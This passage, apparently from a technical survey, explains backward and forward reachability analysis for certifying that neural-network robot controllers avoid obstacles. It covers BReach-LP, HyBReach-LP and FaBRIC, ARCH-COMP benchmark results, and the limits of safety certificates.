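A forward enclosure has to contain every trajectory, including the safe ones, while a backward enclosure only has to contain the states that lead to a collision. If the controller is good, there are few such states, and they lie close to the obstacle.

The ideal field for the ground robot is an extreme case, because its formula implies that no state leads into the square after one step, except perhaps the exact centre, where the formula divides by zero. A robot to the right of the centre moves right by a full unit, which takes it past the right edge. A robot to the left of the centre ends up beyond the left edge, unless it is far enough from the horizontal axis, in which case the vertical push takes it past the top or bottom edge. P(1) is therefore empty apart from that one point, and every later set would be empty too, since an empty set has no predecessors.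 Rober and colleagues point out that a backward algorithm can stop early in this situation, whereas a forward analysis has to continue to the horizon.

A continuous network cannot quite achieve this. The field points outward along the edges of the square, and any continuous field that does so must be zero somewhere inside. If the network imitates the field closely, a robot at some position inside the square stays there, so P(t) contains that position at every step.

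The algorithm can still stop early if P(1) lies inside the obstacle. In that case, any state that leads into P(1) also leads into the obstacle, so it already belongs to P(1). The same reasoning applies to each later set, so none can extend beyond the obstacle. One backward step therefore proves that every start outside the obstacle is safe over every horizon.

The direction of analysis also affects how errors grow. Near the decision boundary of the steering law π(p) = clip(10p, −1, 1), a forward step multiplies differences in height by 11, so a backward step divides them by 11. If a loop instead halves the state at every step, forward errors halve and backward errors double. Backward analysis therefore suits controllers that drive robots apart around an obstacle better than controllers that bring them together at a goal.

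### BReach-LP

Running a network in reverse is difficult. A ReLU outputs 0 for every input that is zero or negative, so a single output can correspond to infinitely many inputs. The weight matrices may also have no inverse. BReach-LP, the algorithm in the conference paper by Rober and colleagues, avoids both problems because it only ever bounds the network in the ordinary direction, from states to commands. For linear dynamics and a target set, which is initially the obstacle, it works as follows:

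1. Ignore the network and find a box that contains every state from which some command within the control limits leads into the target. This takes two linear programs per state variable, one for its smallest value and one for its largest.
2. Use CROWN to find affine bounds on the network over this box.
3. Find the smallest and largest value of each variable among the states in the box from which some command between the bounds leads into the target. This again takes two linear programs per variable.
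4. Take the resulting box as the new target and repeat.

For the ground robot, with velocities between −1 and 1, the box in step 1 extends from −2 to 2 in both coordinates. It contains every state from which the network, acting within its limits, could send the robot into the obstacle. The bounds from CROWN are therefore valid for all of these states, and the linear programs in step 3 then discard those from which the bounds rule out a collision.

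Step 3 keeps a state if even one command between the bounds leads into the obstacle. This matters for soundness because it ensures that the set contains every dangerous state. Requiring every such command to lead into the obstacle would produce an inner set, which may miss dangerous states. An inner set is useful when the target is a goal, because every state in it is certain to reach the goal.

The method also needs an operating region, which limits the states it considers. An obstacle's position does not determine a vehicle's speed when it hits the obstacle, so without a bound on speed, the backward sets could include states that no real vehicle would be in.

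### The steering law in reverse

For the steering law and an obstacle ahead at heights from −1 to 1, the true set P(1) contains the heights within 1/11 (about 0.09) of the decision boundary.

Commands are limited to between −1 and 1, so some allowed command leads to the obstacle's heights from anywhere in [−2, 2]. Over this range, CROWN's lower bound on the command is 5.25p − 9.5. A robot above the boundary can end up at 1 or lower only if

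p + 5.25p − 9.5 ≤ 1,

which gives p ≤ 1.68. By symmetry, the computed set is [−1.68, 1.68], about 18 times as wide as the true one.

Splitting the range tightens the result. On the cell [0, 2], the lower bound on the command becomes 0.5p, and the set extends only to 0.67. With another cut at 0.5, neither neuron switches anywhere in the cell [0.5, 2], so the bounds there are exact and show that the robot always steers up. No state in this cell leads to the obstacle, so the tool can discard it. On the remaining cell, [0, 0.5], the lower bound is 2p and the set extends to 0.33.

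DRIP, which Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei published in 2023, tightens the result without splitting. As Akinwande and colleagues describe it, DRIP bounds the network again over each backprojection set it computes. For the steering law, bounding the network over [−1.68, 1.68] instead of [−2, 2] gives a backprojection set of [−1.41, 1.41], and bounding it over that interval gives [−1.19, 1.19].

| How the tool bounds the network | Distance the computed set extends from the boundary |
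|---|---|
| Once, over [−2, 2] | 1.68 |
| On two cells, with a cut at 0 | 0.67 |
| On four cells, with cuts at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Repeatedly, over the previous result, 10 passes | 0.39 |
| Repeatedly, over the previous result, 22 passes | 0.09 (exact) |

The repeated passes reach the exact answer because the interval eventually narrows until neither neuron switches within it. A forward tool cannot shrink its region this way, because it has to bound the network over all the states it has computed, dangerous or not.

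### HyBReach-LP

Over several steps, BReach-LP has the same weakness as concrete forward computation, because it starts each step from the previous box. Rober and colleagues first addressed this in ReBReach-LP, which computes all the boxes and then refines them with further linear programs. HyBReach-LP, from their longer article, includes the additional constraints from the start. A state counts as dangerous at step t only if some sequence of commands, each within the network's bounds, leads from it through all the later boxes into the obstacle.

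The comparison of the three algorithms uses a double integrator. The error is the excess area of the last box relative to the smallest box around the true set, and the times come from the longer article's improved code.

| Algorithm | Time (seconds) | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | 0.86 | 24.5 |
| HyBReach-LP | 0.84 | 4.68 |
| ReBReach-LP | 1.43 | 2.97 |

HyBReach-LP also splits the box from step 1, using simulations to choose the cuts. It samples states in the box and draws a smaller box Q around the samples that reach the obstacle. Any box that contains the true set must contain Q, so cuts inside Q cannot improve the result. The algorithm therefore separates Q from the rest of the box and keeps splitting the cell furthest from Q. It stops splitting a cell when the cell is very small or when no state in it satisfies the constraints.

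On the double integrator, Rober and colleagues found that these guided cuts took two seconds to reach the lowest error their method could achieve. A uniform 12 × 12 grid took five seconds and did not reach it. That lowest error was not zero. The algorithm encloses the results of all the cells in one box after each step, so even with finer cells, a sequence of states can pass through every box without passing through the true sets.

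### The ground robot certified

HyBReach-LP certified the ground robot as safe when it started in the box around (−5, 0), where Reach-LP had failed. It used 12 guided cells and so needed at most 48 linear programs per step. These cells divide the region around the obstacle rather than the initial set, so the analyst did not have to find the decision boundary among the starting states. The run took 2.0 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for the failed forward run.

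The computed sets stayed close to the square and never reached the initial set. To check that the method also detects bad controllers, Rober and colleagues trained a network on a modified field that steers the robot to the origin from some states. The backward sets then grew until they covered the initial set, so certification correctly failed.

The backward sets depend on the obstacle and the controller but not on the initial set, so an analyst can use one backward run to check any number of starting regions. Each obstacle requires its own backward run, unless the analyst encloses several in one larger target. A forward run covers only one starting region, but the analyst can check it against any number of obstacles.

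Rober and colleagues used BReach-MILP for the version of the robot with the angle-wraparound defect. Like OVERT, BReach-MILP encodes the dynamics and the network in a mixed-integer program.

### A quadrotor with six state variables

The largest test in the article uses a linearized quadrotor with a position and a velocity in each of three directions. Its network has two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The obstacle is a block with a half-width of 1 centred at (0, 0, 2.5). The quadrotor starts near (−5, 0, 2.5) and flies towards the obstacle at a speed of about 0.97.

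The network imitates a field that accelerates the quadrotor sideways at full strength, away from the centre plane. The starting positions extend 0.25 to either side of this plane, so the ideal trajectories split around the obstacle. This makes the quadrotor a more relevant test of the two-sided problem than most six-variable benchmarks, although Rober and colleagues report no forward run on it for comparison.

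HyBReach-LP certified the quadrotor with a budget of 750 cells. The first backward set already lay inside the avoid set, so the calculation could have stopped after one step. Rober and colleagues then measured how much each of their improvements contributed to the speed:

| Configuration | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Uniform cells | 3,796 |
| With a faster way of passing the linear programs to the solver | 2,064 |
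| Also skipping linear programs that cannot enlarge the set | 1,365 |
| Also replacing uniform cells with guided ones | 28 |

Guided splitting accounts for most of the improvement. The coarsest uniform grid that succeeded had five divisions per variable, or 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, more than 20 times as many as guided splitting was allowed. The solver changes alone made the calculation about 2.8 times faster, and guided splitting then sped it up by a further factor of about 49.

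However, the certificate doesn't rule out fast collisions, because the avoid set includes only states where the quadrotor is inside the block and each component of its velocity is between −1 and 1. The controller does produce higher speeds, since full sideways acceleration takes the ideal quadrotor to a sideways speed of about 2 after one step. The simulated trajectories nevertheless missed the block.

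### When the dangerous states surround the starts

HyBReach-LP also encloses each of its sets in a box, so it can fail for the same geometric reason as a forward tool. Consider a loop on a line in which the next state is the absolute value of the current one:

f(x) = |x| = x + 2 · ReLU(−x).

Let the initial set be [−0.5, 0.5] and let the obstacle cover [1, 2]. After one step, the forward reachable set is the single interval [0, 0.5], which misses the obstacle, so an exact forward computation certifies the loop.

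The states that lead into the obstacle are [1, 2] and [−2, −1]. Neither interval contains a starting state, but their convex hull, [−2, 2], contains every starting state. A single convex set therefore cannot certify this loop in the backward direction, however tightly the tool bounds the network.

The forward separation test applies here with the sets exchanged. A convex backward set can certify step t if and only if the convex hull of P(t) misses the initial set. Backward analysis therefore fails when the dangerous states lie around the initial set, just as forward analysis fails when the reachable states lie around the obstacle. Either analysis can succeed when the other fails, and a pass in either direction is a proof, so an analyst can try both. If both fail, the analyst has to split a set or use non-convex sets.

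Splitting the absolute-value example at zero would separate the two dangerous intervals. HyBReach-LP as published would lose this separation, because it draws a single box around the results from all the cells. To preserve it, the tool would have to compare each cell's result with the initial set before merging the results.

Backward false alarms also occur with trained controllers. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* reports an example for a double integrator that starts with a position between −1.25 and 0.25 and a velocity between 0.4 and 0.6. The states to avoid were positions from 4.5 to 5 at low speed. BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP both produced boxes that overlapped the initial set, although the exact backward sets did not. The experiment did not show whether the false alarms came from the shape of the boxes, the bounds on the network, or both.

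### Non-convex backward sets

The exact sets in that experiment were hybrid zonotopes. To go back one step, the method keeps only the state-command pairs that the dynamics take into the target, then drops the commands. Again, it never inverts the network.

Computing five backward sets took 0.05 seconds, and checking them against the initial set with mixed-integer programs took 0.64 seconds. BReach-LP took 1.23 seconds and ReBReach-LP took 11.7 seconds to reach the wrong verdict, but they ran in a different programming language. The exact method took about as long on a robot with four state variables. The last set for the double integrator had 85 binary variables, and each further step would add 17, so these times are a poor basis for predicting run times over long horizons.

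For nonlinear dynamics, *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) encloses the graph of the dynamics in a union of polytopes. It considers two ways to build this enclosure. One approximates each function with linear pieces and adds the same error margin everywhere. The other uses upper and lower bounds from OVERT, and the gap between them varies along the curve. OVERT's bounds are usually tighter, but the resulting set needs more equations and continuous variables.

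Zhang and colleagues criticise the earlier methods based on linear programs because the sets those methods compute are usually boxes and tend to be conservative. The sets Zhang and colleagues compute would keep the two dangerous intervals in the absolute-value example separate, as long as the enclosure error did not fill the gap between them.

### Tighter boxes for nonlinear systems

FaBRIC, by Akinwande and colleagues, uses boxes again and aims to compute them faster and more tightly. Its backward algorithm, DRiPy, extends DRIP to nonlinear dynamics. It encloses the dynamics in polyhedra, as OvertPoly does, and solves mixed-integer programs to find each new box. DRiPy repeats this until a pass shrinks the volume by less than a chosen fraction (1% in the experiments) or it reaches the maximum number of passes (ten in the experiments).

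Akinwande and colleagues compared DRiPy with a two-step version of the earlier mixed-integer method, which they call HyBReach-MILP. Their benchmarks were an actuated cart called TORA, a unicycle model of a car, and a model of an aircraft's attitude, each with controllers of three sizes. The table gives the ranges over these controllers for five symbolic steps back from the avoid set.

| Benchmark | HyBReach-MILP: volume, time | DRiPy without refinement: volume | DRiPy with refinement: volume, time |
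|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 0.14, 1.1–1.4 s | 0.16–0.17 | 0.04, 5.2–6.7 s |
| Unicycle | 1,700–1,840, 4,740–5,501 s | 151 | 40–42, 125–1,898 s |
| Attitude | 373,000, 1,872–2,257 s | 25,700 | 125, 627–1,166 s |

With refinement, DRiPy's boxes were over 40 times smaller than HyBReach-MILP's on the unicycle and over 2,900 times smaller on the attitude model. HyBReach-MILP's box covered 63% of the attitude model's operating region, which has a volume of about 593,000, while DRiPy's refined box covered 0.02%. A box as large as HyBReach-MILP's would rarely have certified anything.

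Part of this gap comes from the time limit. HyBReach-MILP often hit the limit of 900 seconds per solver call, and Akinwande and colleagues then had to use the looser bound the solver had proved by that point. They also gave HyBReach-MILP a coarser approximation of the attitude dynamics, because it timed out otherwise. On TORA, where time was not a problem, HyBReach-MILP was faster than DRiPy and slightly tighter than DRiPy without refinement. The results therefore show a large advantage under a practical time limit, but not that HyBReach-MILP's formulation is inherently thousands of times looser.

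### Inner sets for reaching a goal

*BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026) computes inner approximations of backward reachable sets for nonlinear feedback loops. If the whole initial set lies inside such an approximation for the goal, every robot that starts there reaches the goal. This complements an obstacle check, which a robot can pass by stalling before it reaches either the obstacle or the goal.

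FaBRIC includes its own methods for computing inner sets. They start from an outer box, choose a smaller box inside it, and accept the smaller box only if a forward computation proves that every state in it reaches the goal. One method samples states in the outer box and searches for the largest box inside the convex hull of the samples that reach the goal. If the true set is non-convex or has a hole, that hull can include states that miss the goal, and the forward check rejects any box that contains them.

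Akinwande and colleagues reimplemented the BURNS algorithm to compare it with their own methods. BURNS found larger inner sets than their methods on TORA, but on the unicycle it found no set with a positive volume, while all of their methods did. They note that BURNS has difficulty finding suitable sample states in six dimensions.

### Meeting in the middle

FaBRIC divides the horizon between the two directions. To check an avoid set over T steps, it computes F forward steps from the initial set and B backward steps from the avoid set, with F + B = T. If no forward set intersects the avoid set, and the last forward set doesn't intersect any of the backward sets, then no robot starting in the initial set can collide within T steps.

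Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) outlined this combination in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* before they had results. They defined backward sets as the states from which every possible disturbance leads into the target. This definition suits a goal, but for an obstacle it would omit states from which only some disturbances cause a collision. The FaBRIC paper corrects this by defining separate sets for states that must reach a goal and states that may reach an obstacle.

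The next table compares the combined avoid check with forward analysis alone, again as ranges over the three controllers.

| Benchmark | Steps forward and backward | Forward only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 and 5 | 2.0–3.3 s | 6.4–8.9 s |
| Unicycle | 47 and 3 | 1,158–2,928 s | 260–409 s |
| Attitude | 8 and 2 | 5,823–7,223 s | 3,459–4,182 s |

On the unicycle, replacing only the last three of 50 forward steps with backward steps made the check four to seven times faster, which suggests that the forward computation spent most of its time near the end. On TORA, the forward computation was so quick that the backward steps only added time. A purely forward analysis also checks whether the robot reaches its goal, while FaBRIC needs a separate run for that. Counting both runs, FaBRIC is still faster on the unicycle but slower on the attitude model.

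The unicycle's published specification is also inconsistent, because the operating region limits the speed to between −1 and 1 but the car starts at about 1.5. A backward search confined to that region cannot find dangerous states at higher speeds, so the combined proof is valid only if the car has slowed to 1 or less by the time the forward and backward analyses meet, or if the listed region is a misprint.

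These experiments measure computation time and do not test cases where trajectories pass on both sides of an obstacle. Forward analysis alone, using boxes, also verified every benchmark, so the convex hull of the reachable states did not intersect the avoid set at any step.

For a two-sided passage, the combined method works only if the switch to backward analysis happens early enough. Under the ideal field, the ground robot that starts at (−4.5, 0.5), a corner of the two-sided initial box, has a horizontal position of −1.69 after five steps and −0.92 after six. At step 5, all the robots are still to the left of the square, so a convex set can contain them without touching it. By step 6, the midpoint between this robot and its mirror image is inside the square, so every convex forward set overlaps the square and the check fails. A nine-step check could therefore use five forward steps and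 four backward ones.

Akinwande and colleagues used at least three quarters of the horizon for forward analysis in all their tests. A nine-step horizon would then need at least seven forward steps, and the check would fail at step 6. They leave the automatic choice of the switching time to future work.

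## What this means for certifying robots

Akinwande and colleagues call a failed forward check "inconclusive". The robot may really collide, or the check may have failed only because of the convex hull, loose bounds or accumulated error. These causes need different remedies, so it helps the engineer to identify the cause before using more computation.

### Investigating a failed check

The first step that takes the least computation is to look for a real collision. The tool CORA does this automatically in the ARCH competition, a yearly event in which developers run verification tools on shared problems. As Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the specification, CORA repeats that run with reachable sets, because numerical error in the simulation could have caused the violation. If no run violates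 it, CORA attempts a proof.

CORA verified 14 of the 23 problem instances in its results, found real violations in seven and left two undecided. Most of the instances it did not verify were therefore unsafe. Competition problems are a small and selected sample, so they are weak evidence about how often an alarm on a working robot is false.

Random runs can also miss rare collisions. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) ran a million simulations of a quadcopter following a path past an obstacle and saw seven collisions. At that rate, 10,000 runs would have a 93% chance of showing none. The computed reachable set overlapped the obstacle, and Nath and colleagues argue that this directly certifies the potential for a collision. But a reachable set that is too large can overlap an obstacle even when no collision is possible. In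 this case, the seven simulated collisions showed that the danger was real.

The overlap is more useful as a guide to where to search. The engineer can sample only from the cells whose sets hit the obstacle and, if robots from one cell pass on both sides, bisect between them. If this search finds no collision, a few further tests help to separate the causes:

1. Take the first step at which the check fails and plot the simulated states at that step. If the segment between two of them crosses the obstacle, the engineer has to split the initial set, use a non-convex set or compute backward.
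2. If no segment crosses, recompute the step symbolically from the initial set. If the overlap disappears, accumulated error caused the alarm, and selective refinement like CARV's is the natural remedy.
3. If the overlap remains, split the initial set. Sets that shrink much faster than their cells point to loose bounds on the network or the dynamics.
4. Simulate again from any cells that keep failing as they get smaller, since they may contain a real collision.

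When the budget runs out, the engineer can still certify the cells that passed and forbid the robot to start in the others. CORA's proof for a cart balancing a pole is restricted in this way. It covers an initial set with 40% of the specified width in each of four variables, which is less than 3% of the specified volume.

### What the ARCH tools have verified

The 2026 competition had 12 benchmarks and four tools. In nearly all the benchmarks, the controller reads the exact state at fixed intervals and the machine moves in continuous time between readings, so a safety proof also rules out collisions between control steps. The table gives CORA's results on some of the benchmarks.

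| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden neurons | Horizon | Result and time | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | Verified, 3.2 s | Keep a safe distance |
| Unicycle car | 4 | 500 | 10 s | Verified, 8.0 s | Reach a goal |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s | Verified, 5.2 s | Avoid a box of states |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | Verified, 33 s | Reach an altitude band |
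| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | Undecided, 95 s | Keep below a speed limit |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | Verified, 412 s | Pass an obstacle, reach a goal |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | Verified, 2.3 s | Pass an obstacle, reach a goal |

Only the navigation task puts an obstacle in the middle of a robot's free space. The robot starts at rest in a small square around (3, 3). The obstacle covers the square from 1 to 2 in both coordinates, and the goal lies directly behind it, around (0, 0). Verification with CORA proved that the robot reaches the goal from every start without touching the obstacle. By the loop argument, all the trajectories therefore go round the obstacle the same way, so the task doesn't test two-sided passage, although its layout looks as if it would.

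A benchmark for two-sided passage would have to drop the goal requirement, use separate starting regions or allow the controller to jump.

Even one-sided passage is hard for current tools. In the discrete-time comparison by Akinwande and colleagues, only CORA and their own tool, CLIPPER, certified the navigation task. Of the other four tools, two were inconclusive on both controllers and two did not support them.

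The competition also includes VerticalCAS, an aircraft system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. Nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, score the possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the highest score, so its output can jump between "climb" and "descend". In the benchmark, the pilot's aircraft is about 130 feet above another aircraft and descending towards it. The two must not come within 100 feet of each other vertically at any of ten one-second steps.

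CORA checked safety under two assumptions about the pilot's acceleration. It proved safety under both for an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, but only under the milder one for 22.5. At 25.5 and 28.5, it found violations under both. The verified cases do not involve two-sided passage, which would require an aircraft to cross the 200-foot danger band between two steps. The accelerations allowed in the benchmark are too small for that within ten seconds.

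### Aircraft, a racing car and groups of robots

ACAS Xu, a related system that gives horizontal turn advice to drones, can send a drone past an intruder on either side. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, analysed it in a closed loop. They divided the states into small cells and computed backward from collisions, so they never had to enclose left-hand and right-hand routes in one convex set. They assumed perfect sensing, an immediate response to each advisory and an intruder flying straight. Even under these favourable assumptions, they found real collisions when they refined the cells, so the failed proof pointed to a defect in the system.

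Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) studied a small racing car in *Case Study: Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller*. Its network steers directly from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The verification tools of the time could handle about 40 beams, while the car's real sensor has 1,081. The car has to stay between the walls of a track with no obstacle in the middle, so it never has to choose which side to pass on. In experiments with the real car, verification predicted safe driving well only where the surroundings resembled the model.

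Two robots that meet can pass each other on either side. In *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024) compute backward sets of relative states for each pair of robots, allowing for errors in the measured states, and test groups of up to ten robots. Because the method works backward, the space between the two ways of passing does not by itself make it report a possible collision.

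### Generative planners with a small tracking controller

A generative motion planner draws its plans at random from a distribution learned from examples. From the same start, one plan may go above an obstacle and the next below it. Such planners can have millions of parameters, whereas Nath and colleagues put the limit of reachability tools at a few hundred neurons. Their method, published in September 2025, leaves the planner out of the proof:

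1. Draw a plan from the planner and treat its points as fixed numbers.
2. Let a small network, the tracking controller, steer the robot along the plan. Its inputs are the differences between the robot's state and the next few points of the plan.
3. Link the controller and the dynamics for all the steps in one symbolic calculation. Compute a box for each step that holds for every start in the initial set and every disturbance within stated limits.
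4. Accept the plan if every box misses the obstacles and the last box lies inside the goal region.

The boxes stay small partly because the controller is tiny, with two hidden layers of eight neurons in most of the tests. Feedback also helps by pushing a robot that is left of the plan to the right, so robots that start apart come together. If each step halves the distance from the plan and a disturbance adds at most 0.05, a robot that starts 0.15 away stays within 0.15, and after many steps its distance is close to 0.1 or less. The steering law, by contrast, multiplies differences by 11 at each step near its decision boundary. With a fixed plan, the loop contains no decision boundary, because every robot follows the same route.

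Nath and colleagues computed reachable sets without this division of labour, for a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons. The sets grew without bound, although the simulated trajectories did not. Larger tracking controllers had a milder form of the problem. They followed the examples more accurately than smaller ones and had smaller true reachable sets, but their computed sets were larger.

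All of the following runs cover 100 steps and used a desktop computer with a graphics card:

| Robot | State variables | Simulated time | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 101 s |
| Planar quadcopter | 6 | 5 s | 123 s (average) |
| Three-dimensional quadcopter | 12 | 5 s | 2,153 s |

The largest robot is a quadcopter with twelve state variables, which is a lot for this field. The proof shows that it flies past a spherical obstacle of radius 1 m. However, the proof allows an initial error of only 0.1 m in each position coordinate and none in the other nine variables, which include the velocities and angles. A real quadcopter's sensors would not measure those nine exactly.

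On the planar quadcopter, tracking alone made the plans safer. Of 126 plans from a diffusion planner, which builds a plan by gradually removing noise, 78.5% were safe when executed directly and 94.4% with the tracking controller. For 108 plans from a second type of planner, the figures were 68.5% and 81.5%. With a vision-language model that planned from pictures, only 16% of 50 trials were safe even with tracking. Nath and colleagues report 100% safety for certified plans in each case, which follows from discarding every plan that fails the check. This figure applies to the model of the robot and does not measure how often a planner produces a plan that passes.

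### Choosing the side before verifying

The same method can certify passage on both sides of an obstacle. Nath and colleagues picked an initial set from which the diffusion planner draws plans both above and below the obstacle, and built a library of five certified plans. At run time, the robot draws a new plan, finds the closest one in the library and tracks that one to the end. Two stored plans were already enough to imitate the planner's behaviour well.

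The choice between stored plans can change abruptly between nearby starting states, so the robot never has to stall between the two routes. Each proof covers one plan that passes the obstacle on one side, so a single box per time step is enough to bound the reachable states. Every plan in the library is certified for the whole initial set, so a wrong choice cannot cause a collision. This approach uses ordinary forward reachability, avoids the convex-hull problem, and doesn't require a search for a decision boundary.

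The library also has to contain a plan close to the one the planner would choose. Nath and colleagues proved, for robots without disturbances, that if a draw has probability p of landing close enough to a given safe plan, then ln(1/α)/p draws are enough to get such a plan with probability at least 1 − α. For p = 0.1 and a 95% chance, that is 30 draws. A useful but rarely drawn route, with p = 0.001, would need about 3,000 draws, and every plan that passes a first collision check needs its own reachability calculation.

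Wang and colleagues verified a quadrotor with a similar division, in which a separate planner supplies the path and a network follows it by choosing from a finite list of actions. They verified that the quadrotor stays within 0.32 units of the planner's position in each coordinate for 30 control steps. An engineer can then check the path against obstacles enlarged by 0.32 units on every side. The bound holds for the planner movements covered by the proof, so a different path may need a new proof.

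### Training a controller that is easier to verify

A tracking controller is easy to verify because of its task. Engineers can also change how they train a controller that does the whole task, so that it is easier to verify. Ordinary training makes verification harder because an efficient policy tends to leave little clearance, and a proof succeeds only if the computed sets overestimate the reachable states by less than that clearance. Rober, for example, trained a network to imitate an optimising controller, and its simulated trajectories passed very close to one of the state limits.

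Enlarging the constraint during training would restore some clearance, but Rober warns that an arbitrary margin can make the policy perform worse. For the ground robot, the shortest route from (−5, 0) to (5, 0) around the square obstacle is 10.25 units long. A margin of 0.5 on every side lengthens it to 10.62, or by 3.6%. In a cluttered room the detour could be much longer, since the same margin closes every gap less than one unit wide.

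Forcing every robot round the same side gets rid of the convex-hull problem, but it too has a drawback, since some robots must take a longer route. For the ground robot's two-sided initial box and a goal at (5, 0), the shortest route over the top is at most about 3% longer than the shortest route underneath, even from the lowest starts. That obstacle is small, and with a long wall and starts near both ends of it, some detours would be far longer.

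Training can push a controller towards such a detour even if nobody intends it. Chaudhury and colleagues recompute the reachable boxes at every training iteration and penalize any overlap with an obstacle. A box that covers both sides of an obstacle overlaps it, so the penalty should favour controllers that keep to one side. None of their experiments isolates this effect. In the largest, they trained a controller to fly a quadrotor model with six state variables past two ball-shaped obstacles, and the boxes missed both obstacles at all 20 steps.

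The ARCH navigation task gives the clearest measurement of how much training can speed up verification. It compares two controllers of the same size, a standard one trained on single states and a robust one trained on whole sets of states. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster, and it verified the standard one only after repeatedly splitting the set of states. The timings do not measure any loss in the robust controller's performance, such as a longer route.

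Computing reachable sets thousands of times makes training slow. Rober proposes using approximate sets guided by simulation, which took 0.33 seconds to compute in an early test, compared with 31.8 seconds for sound symbolic sets. The approximate sets may miss some trajectories, but this is acceptable during training because the finished controller still has to pass a sound check.

Chung and Kousik (2025) avoid the bias towards one side in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*. They derive the training signal from a collision test on the exact, possibly non-convex, output set of a ReLU network, so the empty space between two groups of states adds no penalty. They trained networks with up to 240 neurons. The collision test is a mixed-integer program, which could become slow to solve for control loops that run over many steps.

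### Checks on the moving robot

Before deployment, a false alarm takes up the engineer's time. If the robot runs the check itself, a false alarm makes it stop or switch to a fallback. The check also has to finish before the robot needs the result. The navigation robot updates its command every 0.2 seconds. CORA's faster proof for it took 2.3 seconds, long enough for about 11 updates, and CARV's quadrotor proof took half a minute.

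A robot can cope with slow checks by always having a certified manoeuvre that ends in a safe state, such as standing still. While carrying it out, the robot checks the next manoeuvre and switches only if the check passes in time. Otherwise it finishes the current one. This method is only as safe as that fallback manoeuvre. Stopping may be safe for a cart, but a quadcopter at speed needs room to brake.

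Much of the computation can happen in advance. Nath and colleagues divided a large starting region into cells, made a plan for each, and stored the reachable boxes. Comparing the stored boxes with a new arrangement of obstacles took 0.12 seconds.

The convex-hull problem is also smaller on the moving robot. The initial set only has to cover the uncertainty about the current state, so it includes states that lead to different sides of the obstacle only if the estimate is close to the decision boundary. But a robot approaching an obstacle head-on can get stuck after a false alarm, because it stops, runs the next check from almost the same state and gets the same alarm. A fallback that commits to one side would get it moving again.

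Other methods design a safe motion during each control cycle instead of checking a given controller. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) computes a planned path, a feedback controller and a verified tube around the path together. The method runs up to 67 times per second and handles systems with up to 168 state variables. Any neural network in its loop is a model of the dynamics, so the speed does not carry over to certifying an existing neural controller. The result does show that a verified tube around one path can be computed within a control cycle.

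### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate is a statement about a model, and a small change to the model can make that statement false. CORA proved that a pendulum in the ARCH competition meets its specification in continuous time. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous motion with Euler steps, which treat the rate of change as constant during each step, and found that the specification no longer held. The same happened with two controllers for TORA, the actuated cart. Engineers therefore must choose the model carefully and include a disturbance large enough to cover its error. The unicycle benchmark allows an error of only 0.0001 in the car's acceleration, which would be very optimistic for a real car.

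Learned dynamics raise the same problem. Nath and colleagues also ran their method with networks in place of the equations of motion, and those proofs apply only to the networks. They tested a real wheeled robot too, and it stayed inside the computed sets on both routes they show. This supports their disturbance limits for that robot and floor, but two routes are too few to establish them.

Most of the proofs also assume that the controller knows the state. To verify a controller that uses camera images, researchers can replace the camera with a generative network that turns a state into an image. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a controller of this kind for a taxiing aircraft. The combined network has four inputs, two for the aircraft's state and two latent variables of the image generator. A proof about this network covers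 only the images the generator can produce, and the real camera may produce others. Rober adds that robots often combine estimation, planning and control, and that existing methods cannot handle a loop that also contains an optimisation-based planner.

Verification can handle moving obstacles easily because the avoid set can be different at each step, but predicting how they will move is difficult. The ARCH problems specify this motion in advance, with a lead car that brakes in a set way and an intruder that holds its course. A pedestrian who can walk at 1.5 m/s in any direction might be anywhere within 7.5 m of the starting point after five seconds. An avoid set that large would block most routes, so a robot among people has to use short horizons and repeat the check often.

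Verification over a finite horizon does not cover what happens afterwards. Chaudhury and colleagues solved this problem for a simulated vehicle by training it to settle near its goal. The computed set at step 23 lay inside the one at step 22, so a vehicle in the step-22 set never leaves it. That set misses both obstacles, so the vehicle stays safe as long as the model holds. But the set is about 5.5 units long and the goal region is only one unit wide, so the proof does not show that the vehicle stays at its goal.
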